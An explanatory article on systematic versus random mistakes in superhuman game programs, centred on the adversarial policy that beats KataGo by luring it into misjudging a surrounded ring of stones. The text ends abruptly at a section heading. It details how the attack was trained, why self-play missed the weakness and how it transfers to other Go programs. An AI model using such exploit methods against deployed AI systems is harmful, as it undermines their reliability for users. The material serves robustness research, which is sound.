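# Systematic and random errors in superhuman game-playing AI

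## How game-playing systems choose moves and what counts as a mistake

Chess programs overtook the best human players around 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Go programs took longer. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, and Go programs have grown stronger since (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*). These programs are superhuman, meaning that they are stronger than any person in ordinary games, but they still make mistakes. A program might go wrong nearly every time it meets a certain kind of position, or it might go wrong once and play correctly the next time. This difference determines whether an opponent can cause the mistake on purpose.

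A superhuman Go program can overlook a simple move that decides the game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu that was then the strongest publicly available Go program. In the game the paper describes in most detail, KataGo played Black with a search budget well into the superhuman range. Before move 10, it estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. White placed a few stones that looked lost in one quarter of the board and, from move 74, used them to help surround a large black formation that had closed into a ring. Up to move 189, Black could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. The saving moves were simple, and the Go expert on the team judged that someone who had played for only a few months might have found one. KataGo played elsewhere, after which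 the ring could not escape, and it was still behind after another 109 moves.

Wu's suggestion was that programs like his misjudge groups that loop round and join up with themselves, which ordinary games seldom produce.

### The rules behind the lost group

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid, and stones never move once placed. Each player tries to control more of the board than the other. White receives about seven points, called komi, as compensation for playing second.

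In Go, a stone's liberties are the empty points directly beside it along the lines. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a string and share their liberties. When the opponent fills a string's last liberty, the whole string comes off the board. The British Go Association's *How to Play* uses "group" for several strings of the same colour that lie close together.

A player may not place a stone where it would have no liberties, unless the move captures something. A group with two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes, is therefore alive, because the opponent would have to fill both and may not fill either one first. A group is dead if it is surrounded by living enemy stones and cannot make two eyes. Players rarely capture dead stones during the game. They remove them at the end, and the rules of the American Go Association (1991) define them as stones that both sides agree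 could not escape capture if play went on. Judging life and death therefore means looking ahead to a capture that may never take place. KataGo made an error of this kind when it failed to defend a ring that White was about to kill.

A weaker player can start with two to nine extra stones on the board, called handicap stones. Wang and colleagues estimate that a human professional with nine handicap stones has a virtually 100% chance of winning against any opponent.

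### How an AlphaZero-style program picks a move

KataGo follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Gleave and colleagues compare its two parts to a human player's intuition and habit of mentally trying out continuations.

A neural network takes in the board and produces two outputs, usually using mostly the same layers for both. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, in effect a forecast of which move a careful search would choose. The value network estimates how the game will end, as a single number. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) scores a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1, and the network estimates the average score to expect.

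Tree search then tests the proposals. The program builds a tree of possible continuations, adding about one position per step. Each step starts from the current position and walks down the tree, and at every branching it takes the move c with the highest total under this rule, which Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, sets out:

V(c) + k · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average value estimate over all positions examined so far below move c, from the perspective of the player to move. P(c) is the policy network's probability for c, N(c) is the number of earlier search steps that went through c, and N is the sum of these counts over all the alternatives. Wu set the constant k to 1.1. The first term is larger for moves that have turned out well so far. The second is larger for moves that the policy network rates highly, and it shrinks as N(c) grows. When the walk leaves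 the known tree, the value network evaluates the new position, and the program updates the averages along the path. This whole step counts as one visit. When the program has used all its visits, it normally plays the move with the most visits.

The policy network strongly influences which moves the search examines. In match play, KataGo initially values an untried move at up to 0.2 below the value of the position it comes from. Suppose the policy network gives one move 99% and a second move 1%, and the value estimates stay constant. With Wu's settings, the formula then gives the second move its first visit only after about 500 visits to the first. If the second move had 0.1% instead, its first visit would come after about 35,000.

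More visits still make KataGo stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that its 2022 network has an Elo rating near 2,740 without search, which is the level of a weak professional. On this scale, a 400-point lead means roughly ten wins for every loss. Eight visits per move raise the rating to about 3,060, and 512 visits raise it to about 4,500. KataGo passes the best humans at around 128 visits; the top human was rated 3,845 at the time. These estimates combine results from matches between different programs, and they assume that a rating earned against one opponent carries over to the next. KataGo's defeats are evidence against that assumption, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but hardly anyone doubts that KataGo outplays every professional with a normal amount of search.

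Self-play trains both outputs. The network begins with random settings, and the program plays game after game against itself. Every position in a finished game carries two lessons: the final result z, and the share of visits π that the search gave to each move. Training adjusts the network so that its value estimate v moves towards z and its move probabilities p move towards π. For a single position the quantity to minimise is

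(z − v)² − Σ π · log p

plus a small penalty on large network weights. A better network makes for a better search, and a better search supplies better targets for the network. AlphaZero went through 21 million games of Go and 44 million of chess in this way, with 800 search steps per move. KataGo's main 2019 run took 4.2 million games and fewer than 30 graphics processors. Part of the saving came from extra things for the network to predict, such as which player will own each point of the board at the end. A bare loss gives no hint of where things went wrong; a wrong forecast of ownership points to the corner that the network misjudged.

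The program also mixes random noise into the policy probabilities at the start of each full search, with a weight of one quarter, to widen the range of moves it tries. But no human or solver checks the results, and the value estimate can only be as good as the games the program happens to play against itself.

Stockfish, in the 2016 version that Silver and colleagues describe, was a classical chess engine. It scored a position by adding up features that its programmers had picked, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, with weights tuned partly by hand and partly by machine. It made up for this crude judgement with speed, searching 70 million positions a second against AlphaZero's 80,000. Stockfish's alpha-beta search assumes the best reply from each side and skips branches that cannot affect the choice. A move's score is then the score at the end of one best line, so a single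 badly misjudged position can decide the move. AlphaZero instead averages its evaluations of all the positions it has examined below a move. Silver and colleagues argue that evaluation errors then tend to cancel, but this holds only for errors that point in different directions. If the network overrates every position in which a certain group still stands, the average over those positions will also be too high.

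### Mistakes, blunders and lost points

Go and chess involve no chance or hidden information, so every position has a true value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly from there. A mistake is a move that lowers this value for the player who makes it, regardless of the program's own estimate of the position. If v(s) is the true value of position s to the player whose turn it is, and q(s, a) is the true value to that same player after move a, then the best move has q(s, a) = v(s). The loss from a move, v(s) − q(s, a), is therefore never negative, and any move with a loss above zero is a mistake.

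If the value records only win, draw or loss, every mistake is a blunder that turns a won position into a drawn or lost one, or a drawn position into a lost one. If the value also records the margin, a move can be a mistake without changing the result. For example, a Go player who is forty points ahead makes a small inaccuracy by choosing a safe move worth three points less than the best one. AlphaZero's training target contains only the result, so training does not penalize such moves. Good human players make them deliberately. Wu observes that strong players in many games aim for simple positions when they are winning.

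Published error rates can count moves that only delay a win together with moves that give the win away. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, checked AlphaZero-style programs against an exact solver for Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid of six rows and seven columns and try to line up four. The solver gives faster wins a higher score. A winning disc dropped onto a board that already holds m discs scores (43 − m)/2, so a win at m = 9 scores 17 and a win at m = 21 scores 11. A program that takes the slower of two forced wins therefore fails to match the solver, although it still has a forced win. They also tested Chomp, in which players take turns biting pieces out of a rectangular grid and whoever has to take the poisoned corner loses. Speed doesn't affect the score in Chomp, so a move from a won position fails the solver's test only if it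 gives the win to the opponent.

### Superhuman, perfect and worst-case strength

Perfect play means choosing, in every position, a move that keeps the best result obtainable from it. A superhuman program plays better than people, but it can still be far from perfect. AlphaZero played 100 games of Go against an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo Zero, with each side taking White in 50. The results reported by Silver and colleagues add up to 52 wins for White and 48 for Black. Because no draws were possible, one colour must be able to win from the empty board with perfect play, though nobody knows which. That colour lost 48 games if it is White or 52 if it is Black, and it must have made a game-losing move in each of them. At least 48 of the 100 games therefore contained a game-losing move by a superhuman program.

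Match scores and Elo ratings measure average-case strength, or how well a program does in the positions that normal opponents bring about. Worst-case strength is how well it does against the opponent best able to beat it. Game theorists measure this as exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent could gain against a fixed player than it would if both sides played perfectly. Go is too large for anyone to compute exploitability exactly, but every opponent that beats the program gives a lower bound on it.

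A system's average-case and worst-case strength can differ greatly. Wang and colleagues trained a program that beat KataGo at superhuman settings in more than 97% of games. The same program lost to a novice on their team, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. No single rating scale can account for all of these results. The team had chosen KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They reasoned that Go is inherently competitive, so average-case strength should predict worst-case strength better there than in most fields.

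### Judging mistakes without an oracle

With an oracle, meaning an exact solver or a table of true values, we can tell at once whether a move was a mistake. Oracles exist for small games such as Connect Four and for the last phase of some large ones. Chess programmers build endgame tablebases by working backwards from finished positions. They first label the positions one move from the end, then those one move earlier, and continue until none are left. The tables that Stockfish used in 2016 gave the best move with six pieces on the board and sometimes with seven. A table for the whole game would need an entry for every position. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, estimates that there are about 10^47 positions in chess and 10^71 in shogi. The usual figure for Go is about 10^172.

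In full chess and full Go, researchers have to judge moves by deeper search or by the outcome of the game. Wang and colleagues combined search with human judgement. Their Go expert picked out by hand the last position in which KataGo could still have won, and the team reran KataGo there with larger search budgets to see when it would find a correct move. Deeper search alone would have been unreliable. In five positions from games that KataGo lost while using a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move when given a billion. A longer search can repeat the network's error because the same network guides it.

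A sudden fall in the program's own estimate is also a poor guide to which move was the mistake. In the lost games, KataGo typically put its winning chances above 99% for most of the game, and the figure often collapsed just one move before White captured the ring. In a sample of 25 games at lower search settings, the last chance to avoid the loss came 6.4 moves before the capture on average.

The outcome of a game is firmer evidence of a mistake than an evaluation is, because a captured ring of stones is gone whatever any evaluation predicted. But a loss alone shows only that the losing side made a mistake somewhere, provided that it started at least level under perfect play. Counting lost games also misses the mistakes that opponents failed to punish, so it gives only a minimum.

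## What makes an error systematic or random

A single lost game cannot show whether the program would repeat its mistake. A tester can find out by setting up the position just before the mistake and having the program choose a move many times.

### Blunder chances and the variance formula

Suppose a tester has the program replay position s many times, keeping the program version, search budget and earlier moves of the game the same. Let p(s) be the chance that the program blunders on any one replay. Its move can still vary by chance, for example because it uses random numbers or because the clock stops the search at a slightly different moment. p(s) also depends on the program's settings, so it may change if the search budget is larger.

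A random lapse is a blunder in a position where p(s) is low, so the program usually plays correctly the next time. A systematic error is a blunder in a recognisable kind of position where p(s) stays close to 1 across examples. The mathematics does not set a threshold for "close". A position with p(s) = 0.5 fits neither description, so it is better to report the number than to choose a label.

Let e be the average of p(s) over ordinary play, with each position weighted by how often it comes up. Now score every position 1 if the program blunders and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of this score, meaning its average squared distance from its own mean, is e(1 − e), and it splits into two parts:

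e(1 − e) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

Here E[ ] is an average over ordinary play, and Var(p) = E[p²] − e² measures how much the blunder chance differs between positions. The identity holds because E[p(1 − p)] = e − E[p²], and adding Var(p) gives e − e² = e(1 − e).

The first term, E[p(1 − p)], is the random part. For a single position, p(1 − p) is zero if the program always blunders there or never does, and it is largest when the program blunders in half the replays. The second term, Var(p), is the systematic part, which is zero if the program is equally likely to blunder in every position.

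The systematic part also determines how often a blunder repeats. Suppose a tester picks a blunder at random from ordinary games and replays the position once. Positions appear among the blunders in proportion to p(s), so the chance of a second blunder is E[p²]/e, which equals e + Var(p)/e. This chance is e when every position is equally risky and 1 when p(s) is always 0 or 1. A tester can therefore estimate Var(p) by replaying each blunder once, without knowing what the blunders have in common.

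### Two programs that fail once in 1,000 games

Suppose each game is decided by a single critical position, so e can be measured per game, and two programs each fail in 1 game in 1,000. Program A is equally likely to fail in every position, so its p(s) is always 0.001. Its random part is 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999, and its systematic part is zero. Program B always fails in one rare kind of position, which comes up in 1 game in 1,000, and never fails elsewhere. Its random part is zero, and its systematic part is 0.001 − 0.000001, which is also 0.000999.

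Over 100 ordinary games, each program loses an average of 0.1 games to this cause and has about a 90% chance of losing none this way. If the games are independent, the number of such losses follows the same distribution for both programs, so they would earn the same rating however many games they played. To tell the programs apart, someone has to look at the lost positions or replay them.

If an opponent forces the rare kind of position in 90% of games, Program A still loses an average of 0.1 games in 100, because it is no more likely to lose from the rare kind than from any other. Program B loses an average of 90. The opponent has changed how often Program B faces each position, which raises its average e, but has not changed its p(s) in any position.

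KataGo is much like Program B. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 explainer of the attack on KataGo, its developer Wu guessed that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in less than 0.1% of games, but the adversary that aims for them wins nearly every time.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studies programs that control simulated cars and bodies. For each starting condition, it defines the chance that the program fails, which is the same quantity as p(s). An opponent with complete control over the starting position can produce a failure most quickly by repeatedly choosing the start where this chance is highest. Real opponents have less control, since the program chooses half the moves.

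Most difficult positions fall between A and B, because they make a blunder more likely but not certain. Suppose Program C meets one kind of difficult position in 1 game in 100, blunders there 10% of the time, and never blunders elsewhere. It also fails in 1 game in 1,000. By the variance formula, its random part is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0009 and its systematic part is 0.000099, so about nine-tenths of its error is random. But an opponent who can force that kind of position in 90% of games raises C's expected losses from 0.1 to 9 per 100 games.

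The simulated bodies in Uesato and colleagues' experiments, which had to stay standing from a given starting posture, behaved this way. In the median case, a trained controller fell about once in 110,000 attempts from random postures. When the postures were picked by a predictor trained on data from earlier, weaker versions of the controller, the controller fell about once in 33 attempts on average. That is only about 3% of the time, but about 3,000 times as often as from random postures. Var(p) is therefore a poor guide to how much an opponent can gain, which depends on how the highest p(s) the opponent can bring about compares with e.

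### Three tests

The most direct test is to replay the same position. The original blunder should not count, because it is the reason the tester chose the position. If the program then blunders in ten replays out of ten, p(s), the probability of a blunder in that position, is probably high, because with any p(s) below 0.74, a run of ten would happen less than 5% of the time. If it plays correctly in all ten, the original blunder was probably a lapse. Wang and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test when they gave KataGo a billion visits in positions it had already lost. KataGo still played the losing move, even though the change in settings favoured it.

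A chess engine stores results from its earlier searches and reuses them on later moves, so an engine started in the middle of a game may choose a different move from one that has played up to that point. A tester trying to reproduce a blunder from the original game therefore has to replay the moves before it too.

A repeated blunder might still depend on an accident of that one position, so the next test is to vary the details. This works best when some changes should preserve the error if the proposed explanation is right, and others should remove it. Wu did this with KataGo's rings. KataGo misjudged the position whether the ring's liberties lay on the outside or between the ring and the group it enclosed. When he cut the ring so that it no longer joined up with itself, but still left the inner group no way out, the misjudgement went away. He reports the same pattern across many positions.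 This is good evidence that the closed ring matters more than the surrounded group or the place of the liberties. However, it concerns only KataGo's estimates, and a program can misjudge a position and still happen to play the right move.

People playing against KataGo have also unintentionally varied the details of the positions. Wang and colleagues stress that the adversary did not depend on a special sequence of moves. Their Go expert learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and then beat a KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90% of games, in positions that neither he nor the adversary had played before. KataGo made the error despite these changes, so the error is tied to a type of position.

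A tester can also try the position on an independently trained system. If the second system makes the same mistake, the cause is probably something they share, such as the training method or network design. If it doesn't, the cause is more likely the first system's code or training run. Wu gave ring positions to three other Go programs, which also misjudged them badly. The tester still needs another way of knowing the right move, because two programs that agree may both be wrong.

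These tests measure different things, so an error can pass one and fail another. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess engine Crafty, gave an example in his answer to Hood's forum question, *Deterministic chess algorithm*. If an engine searches exactly 1,000,000 positions before each move, it plays the same moves with the same scores every game. If it searches 1,000,001, it will usually choose a different move somewhere in the game. A blunder by such an engine repeats on every replay, but searching one extra position might remove it. The blunder might also remain, since Hyatt says only that the games differ.

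The opposite combination also occurs. If a position is so hard that several good, independent programs each blunder in it 10% of the time, they will still play it correctly in most replays, so the error looks like a lapse. But the programs share the weakness, and variations of the position will produce more lapses than ordinary positions do. A tester who ran only ten replays could easily miss the weakness.

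Very different programs can share an error simply because their programmers left out the same few lines of code. *Common bugs of Lichess bots*, a post on the chess site Lichess, describes several weak bots that let won games end in draws because the same position had occurred three times. One of the bots hardly searched at all, while another searched a million positions a second. The post's fix is to record earlier positions and check each new one against them.

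### Engines that repeat every move

A deterministic engine always makes the same choice in the same position under the same conditions, so its p(s) is 0 or 1 for every position and E[p(1 − p)] is zero. All its errors are therefore systematic under the variance formula, even those that have nothing in common.

A bot's habit of repeating its moves can be as useful to an opponent as any blind spot. *Common bugs of Lichess bots* gives an example with sargon-4ply, one of the weak bots. After a fast first game, the author had Stockfish analyse the moves, and it found a knight capture that would have won a piece. In the next game the author repeated the earlier moves, the bot repeated its own, and the author got an easily won endgame. The author could then enter the whole sequence in advance and reach that endgame in any game with White. The same method works with Black. The author needed two attempts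 and reckons that a beginner would need more, improving a little each time.

Even if a deterministic engine loses only 1 ordinary game in 1,000, an opponent who has recorded that game can win the next 100 by replaying the same moves. Strong engines can be deterministic under some conditions. In the Chess.com thread *Stockfish giving deterministic results*, a user reported that Stockfish 11 always played the same game against itself. Another user explained that the repetition disappears when the engine runs on several processor cores. Small differences in timing can also change the game. Hyatt told Hood that Crafty searched 25 million positions a second on his machine, or one every 40 nanoseconds, so stopping the search 40 nanoseconds late was enough to produce a different game.

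Programmers can also add randomness on purpose. *Common bugs of Lichess bots* recommends choosing opening moves at random from a prepared list and adding a small amount of random noise to the engine's evaluations. The random number generator has to be seeded with something that changes, such as the system clock, or the engine will draw the same numbers in every game. These measures stop opponents from repeating the moves of a game they won, but they do little about an error like KataGo's, which persists across many versions of the position.

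The definition can capture this difference if it takes account of kinds of position. Let q(k) be the average of p(s) over the ordinary positions of kind k. The systematic part then splits again:

Var(p) = E[Var(p within k)] + Var(q)

The first term on the right comes from errors tied to exact positions, and the second comes from differences between kinds. If a deterministic engine's mistakes are scattered evenly across all kinds, q(k) is about the same for every kind and nearly all of Var(p) is in the first term. For Program B, all of Var(p) is in the second term. Only the second term counts as systematic error here, because knowing the kind of position helps an opponent who has never seen the exact position only when q(k) differs between kinds.

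Whether errors count as systematic depends on what counts as a kind of position. If "positions in which this engine blunders" were a kind, any collection of blunders would look systematic. A useful description has to identify positions by what is on the board, such as "a large ring of stones around another group", and then predict errors in new examples. A member of Wang's team made a similar distinction in the discussion with Wu, saying that, to the team's knowledge, their attack was the first to consistently beat top programs that used substantial search without repeating specific sequences, such as the key parts of a game the program had once lost.

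### Habits that cost nothing

Some systematic errors do not lose the game. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* mentions in passing the small, somewhat slack moves that AlphaGo played when it evaluated itself as far ahead. This habit would pass the replay test and probably persist through changes of detail, so it is systematic, but it gives away only points. Since p(s) counts blunders, the habit does not add to it while the program really is winning.

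The qualification matters because the program may be wrong about being ahead. According to the same explainer, while KataGo's ring was in danger, its moves elsewhere were often slack in this way, and they used up the turns that could have saved the stones.

A habit can also do damage slowly. In chess, a game can be drawn after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. One of the Lichess bots, larrybot, could have won simply by promoting a pawn to a queen. It delayed the promotion until the fifty-move limit came within range of its search, and the game ended in a fifty-move draw about 82 moves after the simple win first became available. The win was still available after most of the aimless moves, so those moves were not blunders. The blunder came only when too few moves remained to force mate, although its cause had been visible for dozens of moves. To apply the definition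 correctly, a tester has to treat the move count as part of the position.

### Bias, variance and adversarial examples

Statisticians have long divided errors into bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the average of many estimates and the truth, and variance measures how widely the individual estimates scatter around their average. Averaging many independent estimates reduces the variance but leaves the bias where it was. Applied to a single position, with 1 for a blunder and 0 for a correct move, the usual formula gives

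p = p² + p(1 − p)

where p² is the squared bias and p(1 − p) the variance. Averaged over ordinary play, this becomes e = E[p²] + E[p(1 − p)]. The random part is the same as before, and the squared bias is Var(p) + e². For programs that fail once in 1,000 games, e² is one in a million, so the two ways of dividing the error hardly differ.

Classically, however, variance is measured across repeated training runs, not across replays of one finished system. This can change whether an error counts as bias or variance. Suppose one training run happens to leave a Go program with a blind spot that other runs of the same method avoid. The failure counts as bias across replays of that program, because it happens every time, but as variance across training runs. Comparing independently trained systems is a small-scale version of the classical approach, which is one reason its results can disagree with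 those of the replay test.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) apply the replay version to language models, usually with at least 30 answers to each question. They find that variance accounts for a larger share of error as the models reason for longer. Their questions come from fixed test sets, but an opponent in a game can keep returning to the program's worst position, so a high share of variance would be much less reassuring there. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* also objects that the share does not measure how large the errors are.

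Adversarial examples overlap with systematic errors but are a separate idea. The name usually refers to inputs that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a system fail. Even image classifiers that match human accuracy in some settings are vulnerable to them. An input is adversarial because someone went looking for it, but an error is systematic if the system makes it reliably, whether or not anyone is looking. KataGo already had trouble with rings in the rare ordinary games that produced one, and the adversary made such games common.

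An adversarial position may also be one that no real game would reach. Wang and colleagues discuss work by Lan and others, who got KataGo to play badly with fewer than 50 visits by adding two carefully chosen moves to a Go board. In the altered record, KataGo appeared to have just played a poor move. Wang's team objected that an attacker who can dictate KataGo's moves has easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Their own adversary could only place stones or pass, so it had to lead KataGo into the bad position through legal play. An opponent can exploit a high p(s) only if the program's own moves allow the game to reach s.

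## Why strong systems keep systematic errors

AlphaZero-style programs play millions of games against themselves, yet some of their weak spots survive. The usual explanation is that self-play corrects errors that lose games during training, but some kinds of position almost never come up in those games. On this account, the network therefore learns a shortcut that works on the positions it trains on, and the remaining errors are concentrated where the shortcut fails. Every step of this explanation is open to objection.

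### Errors that self-play corrects

If the program keeps losing from a kind of position that its network overrates, training on those results should reduce the error. Wang and colleagues expect that self-play has in this way removed most weaknesses that are easy to find.

Their tests on older versions of KataGo support this. A version from about a quarter of the way through training, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that placed its stones at random. The losses stopped when the team forbade early passes, which shows that the network had been passing too early. The 2022 network lost fewer than half of its games to the same opponent. Similarly, an attack that worked against one of the earliest versions did poorly against later ones.

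Self-play exposes an error only if the other copy of the program can exploit it. Both copies use the same network, so if it rates a threatened ring of black stones as safe, the copy playing Black is unlikely to defend the ring and the copy playing White is unlikely to attack it. Black then wins, which seems to confirm the rating. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) suggests that training against a single opponent of identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration and can leave a program stuck in this way.

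In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go is a way of playing that no opponent can exploit, but practical training has no such guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that only learns to beat its latest version can cycle from rock to paper to scissors forever. The KataGo results include a cycle at a very high level, even though some researchers have argued that such cycles fade in games like Go as the players get stronger. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the adversary.

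Training can even remove habits that happened to protect the program. As the adversary got better at beating later versions of KataGo, it won less often against one of the earliest. The team's Go expert doubted that the early version judged the danger any better. That version played many needless defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save its stones.

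### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

An error can also persist because the training games hardly ever reach the positions where it matters. An attack that Wang and colleagues found before the ring attack is good evidence of this. It beat KataGo's 2022 network, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. After its last move in these games, KataGo estimated its winning chances at above 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary's network, which had trained on such games, predicted the results almost perfectly. Neural networks can therefore learn to judge these positions if they see enough of them.

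The team also built by hand a position that no ordinary game would produce. Black has several separate groups and can always win by joining two of them whenever White threatens to keep them apart. When KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40% of the games. Here White did punish Black's mistakes, so KataGo could have learned to avoid them through self-play if its training had included such positions.

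Large rings in danger are rare too. In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reports that KataGo's estimates for them changed dramatically within two months, once a few tenths of a percent of its training games were started from ring positions. He infers that such positions had previously been much rarer than that in training.

Developers can try to prevent this problem by starting some training games from unusual positions, but they have to choose those positions, which means knowing or guessing where the program is weak. In KataGo's training, 14% of self-play games already start from positions that self-play rarely reaches, according to Tseng and colleagues. Some of these positions come from the Flying Dagger, an opening so complicated that one wrong move can leave a player clearly behind.

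Programs also have trouble with some very common patterns, so rarity cannot be the whole explanation. In a ladder, one player chases a few stones diagonally across the board. Each player has only one move that continues the chase, so the position repeats one point further along. The outcome depends on what the chase runs into, often dozens of moves later on the far side of the board. Ladders are among the first things a beginner learns, yet Wang and colleagues report that many Go programs misjudge them, sometimes even with thousands of visits per move. KataGo avoids the problem because Wu added a hand-written routine that reads ladders and gives the results to the network. A pattern can be hard to learn because it is rare, because it requires information from far away, or both.

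### How a network could miscount a ring

Wu's explanation of the ring error combines these two difficulties. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer updates every point on the board using information from the 3 by 3 block of points around it. Detailed information about a stone therefore travels at most one point per layer. The network also uses global pooling, which gives each point some summaries of the whole board, but these summaries do not identify which stones are connected.

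Knowing how many liberties a string of stones has helps in judging whether it is in danger. Wu suggests that the network learns to count them by passing running totals from stone to stone. At each stone, it adds that stone's liberties to the total arriving from one side and passes the sum on to the other side. In a row of three stones with one, zero and two liberties, the middle stone receives one from the left and two from the right, which with its own zero gives the correct total of three. The method also works for strings with branches, as long as there is only one route between any two stones, a shape mathematicians call a tree.

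Now suppose that 12 stones form a ring and have three liberties in total, each touching only one stone. In each layer, every stone passes on what it has just received plus its own liberties. After 12 layers, the totals have gone once round the ring in both directions. A stone with no liberties of its own has then received three from each side, so its count is six. The count rises to 12 after 24 layers and to 18 after 36.

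| | Liberties counted after 12 layers | After 24 layers | After 36 layers | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ring of 12 stones | 6 | 12 | 18 | 3 |
| Ring with one stone replaced by an enemy stone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The second row covers the case where the replaced stone had no liberties. The remaining 11 stones form an open chain, so the totals stop at its two ends and the count for every stone stays correct.

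A wrong liberty count matters when two groups are racing to capture each other. Each player fills one of the other's liberties per turn, and whoever runs out first loses the stones. If the White stones attacking the ring have five liberties, a ring with three loses the race. If the network's count for the ring is six or more, it would predict that the ring wins, and the program would play elsewhere.

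The calculation is only an illustration, because a real network learns each layer separately and need not add up whole numbers. But the 2022 network has 40 blocks of layers, enough for information to travel round a ring more than once.

To count liberties correctly, the network would have to record where each one came from or which stones it had already counted. Wu compares the failure to do this to a familiar programming mistake, in which code that explores connected points doesn't mark the ones it has visited. Such code is shorter and works on trees, but it fails on loops. Counting correctly would use more of the network's capacity, and training gives little reward for this if the simpler method almost always produces the same count. Very small rings, such as the stones around a single-point eye, should cause no trouble because they are extremely common and a few layers are enough to cover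 the whole shape.

Wu's main evidence is the test described earlier, in which breaking the ring removed the misjudgement even though the inner group was still surrounded. He said he was more than 70% confident that convolution and scarce data are the main reason for the misjudgement, even if some details of his explanation are wrong. But he described the specific idea about double-counted liberties as a hypothesis "without explicit evidence or confirmation".

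The literal version faces two objections. The first, raised in the explainer, is that KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group's liberties lie inside it. Wu replied that this supports his view, since KataGo fails only when a large ring is present. The second, more serious objection is that KataGo doesn't need to learn to count liberties. According to Wang and colleagues, a hand-written routine supplies the counts to the network because earlier programs sometimes overlooked the capture of very large groups.

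However, a group's survival does not depend only on how many liberties it has now. The network must also combine other information along the string, such as where it can make eyes, and it could count some of that twice too. Wu evidently did not think the network's errors were limited to liberties, because when he prepared ring positions for KataGo's training, he varied the number of liberties in some and the number of eyes in others, including eyes that look false but are real. An eye is normally false if the opponent can cut off and capture some of the stones around it. On a ring, those stones may also connect the long way round, which makes the eye real.

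Wang's team also found that KataGo could misjudge a ring with one stone missing. If the network passed totals only between touching stones, the gap should have blocked the totals. The network may treat stones that can easily connect as already connected, so Wu's mechanism could still operate, but nobody has shown this.

### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes. They prepared three pairs of positions in which one board had a complete ring and the other, which differed by one stone or two adjacent stones, did not. The difference did not affect the best move or the safety of any group. In two of the pairs the ring could not be saved, but many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently.

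Each examined layer has 256 channels, each a grid with one number for every point on the board. In one pair of boards from a real game, differing by a single stone, the activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out in the other pairs, though less strongly when the ring was safe. They did not stand out in a control pair where both boards had a broken ring. These channels also differed between the 2022 network and a later version that had trained on ring positions.

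The late divergence is consistent with Wu's account, since information needs many layers to travel round a large ring. But if a network evaluates two boards very differently, its activations must diverge somewhere. A difference across the entire board could also reflect a changed estimate of who is winning, which would be a result of the error, not its cause. The comparison between network versions showed marked differences from around layer 21, and the team accepts that layer 26 may not be the root of the problem. A much stronger test would be to change these channels directly and see whether the misjudgement disappears. Wang and colleagues suggest the channels for such interventions.

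### The same weakness in other Go programs

Three other programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, also misjudged Wu's ring positions, and all three are separate reimplementations of DeepMind's method. A member of Wang's team pointed to a video in which two closed-source Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, appear to misjudge rings too. The cause is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of KataGo's code or of one training run.

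The adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games did far worse against other programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Both programs used enough search to play at a superhuman level. Chance could easily explain the difference between these two win rates, but not the drop from 97%.

To win this way, the adversary has to set up a threatened ring, and the program then has to fail to save it. The program may fail nearly every time even if the adversary seldom sets one up. For example, suppose p(s), the chance that Leela Zero blunders in such a position, were 0.9, but the adversary set up a threatened ring in only 7% of games. The adversary would then win only about 6% of games.

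The adversary struggled with the first part partly because it had trained only against KataGo. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies when it played other programs, so it often predicted their moves wrongly. It is also in a lost position for much of the game, and its trap works only if the opponent doesn't spoil it. A program that is far ahead usually has several moves that all seem to win, and different programs choose differently among them. Some of these moves will save the ring by accident. Wu thought these differences in style mattered less than the lack of training against the other programs, and he expected an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo to win consistently too.

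The results of Wang's team support him. When the adversary beat these programs, it did so by capturing a ring. The team's Go expert, who could adapt his moves to his opponent, also used the strategy to beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Even the adversary's low win rates are far higher than its general ability would predict. One team member calculated that a person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked player would be among the 250 best players.

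### A Go program without convolutions

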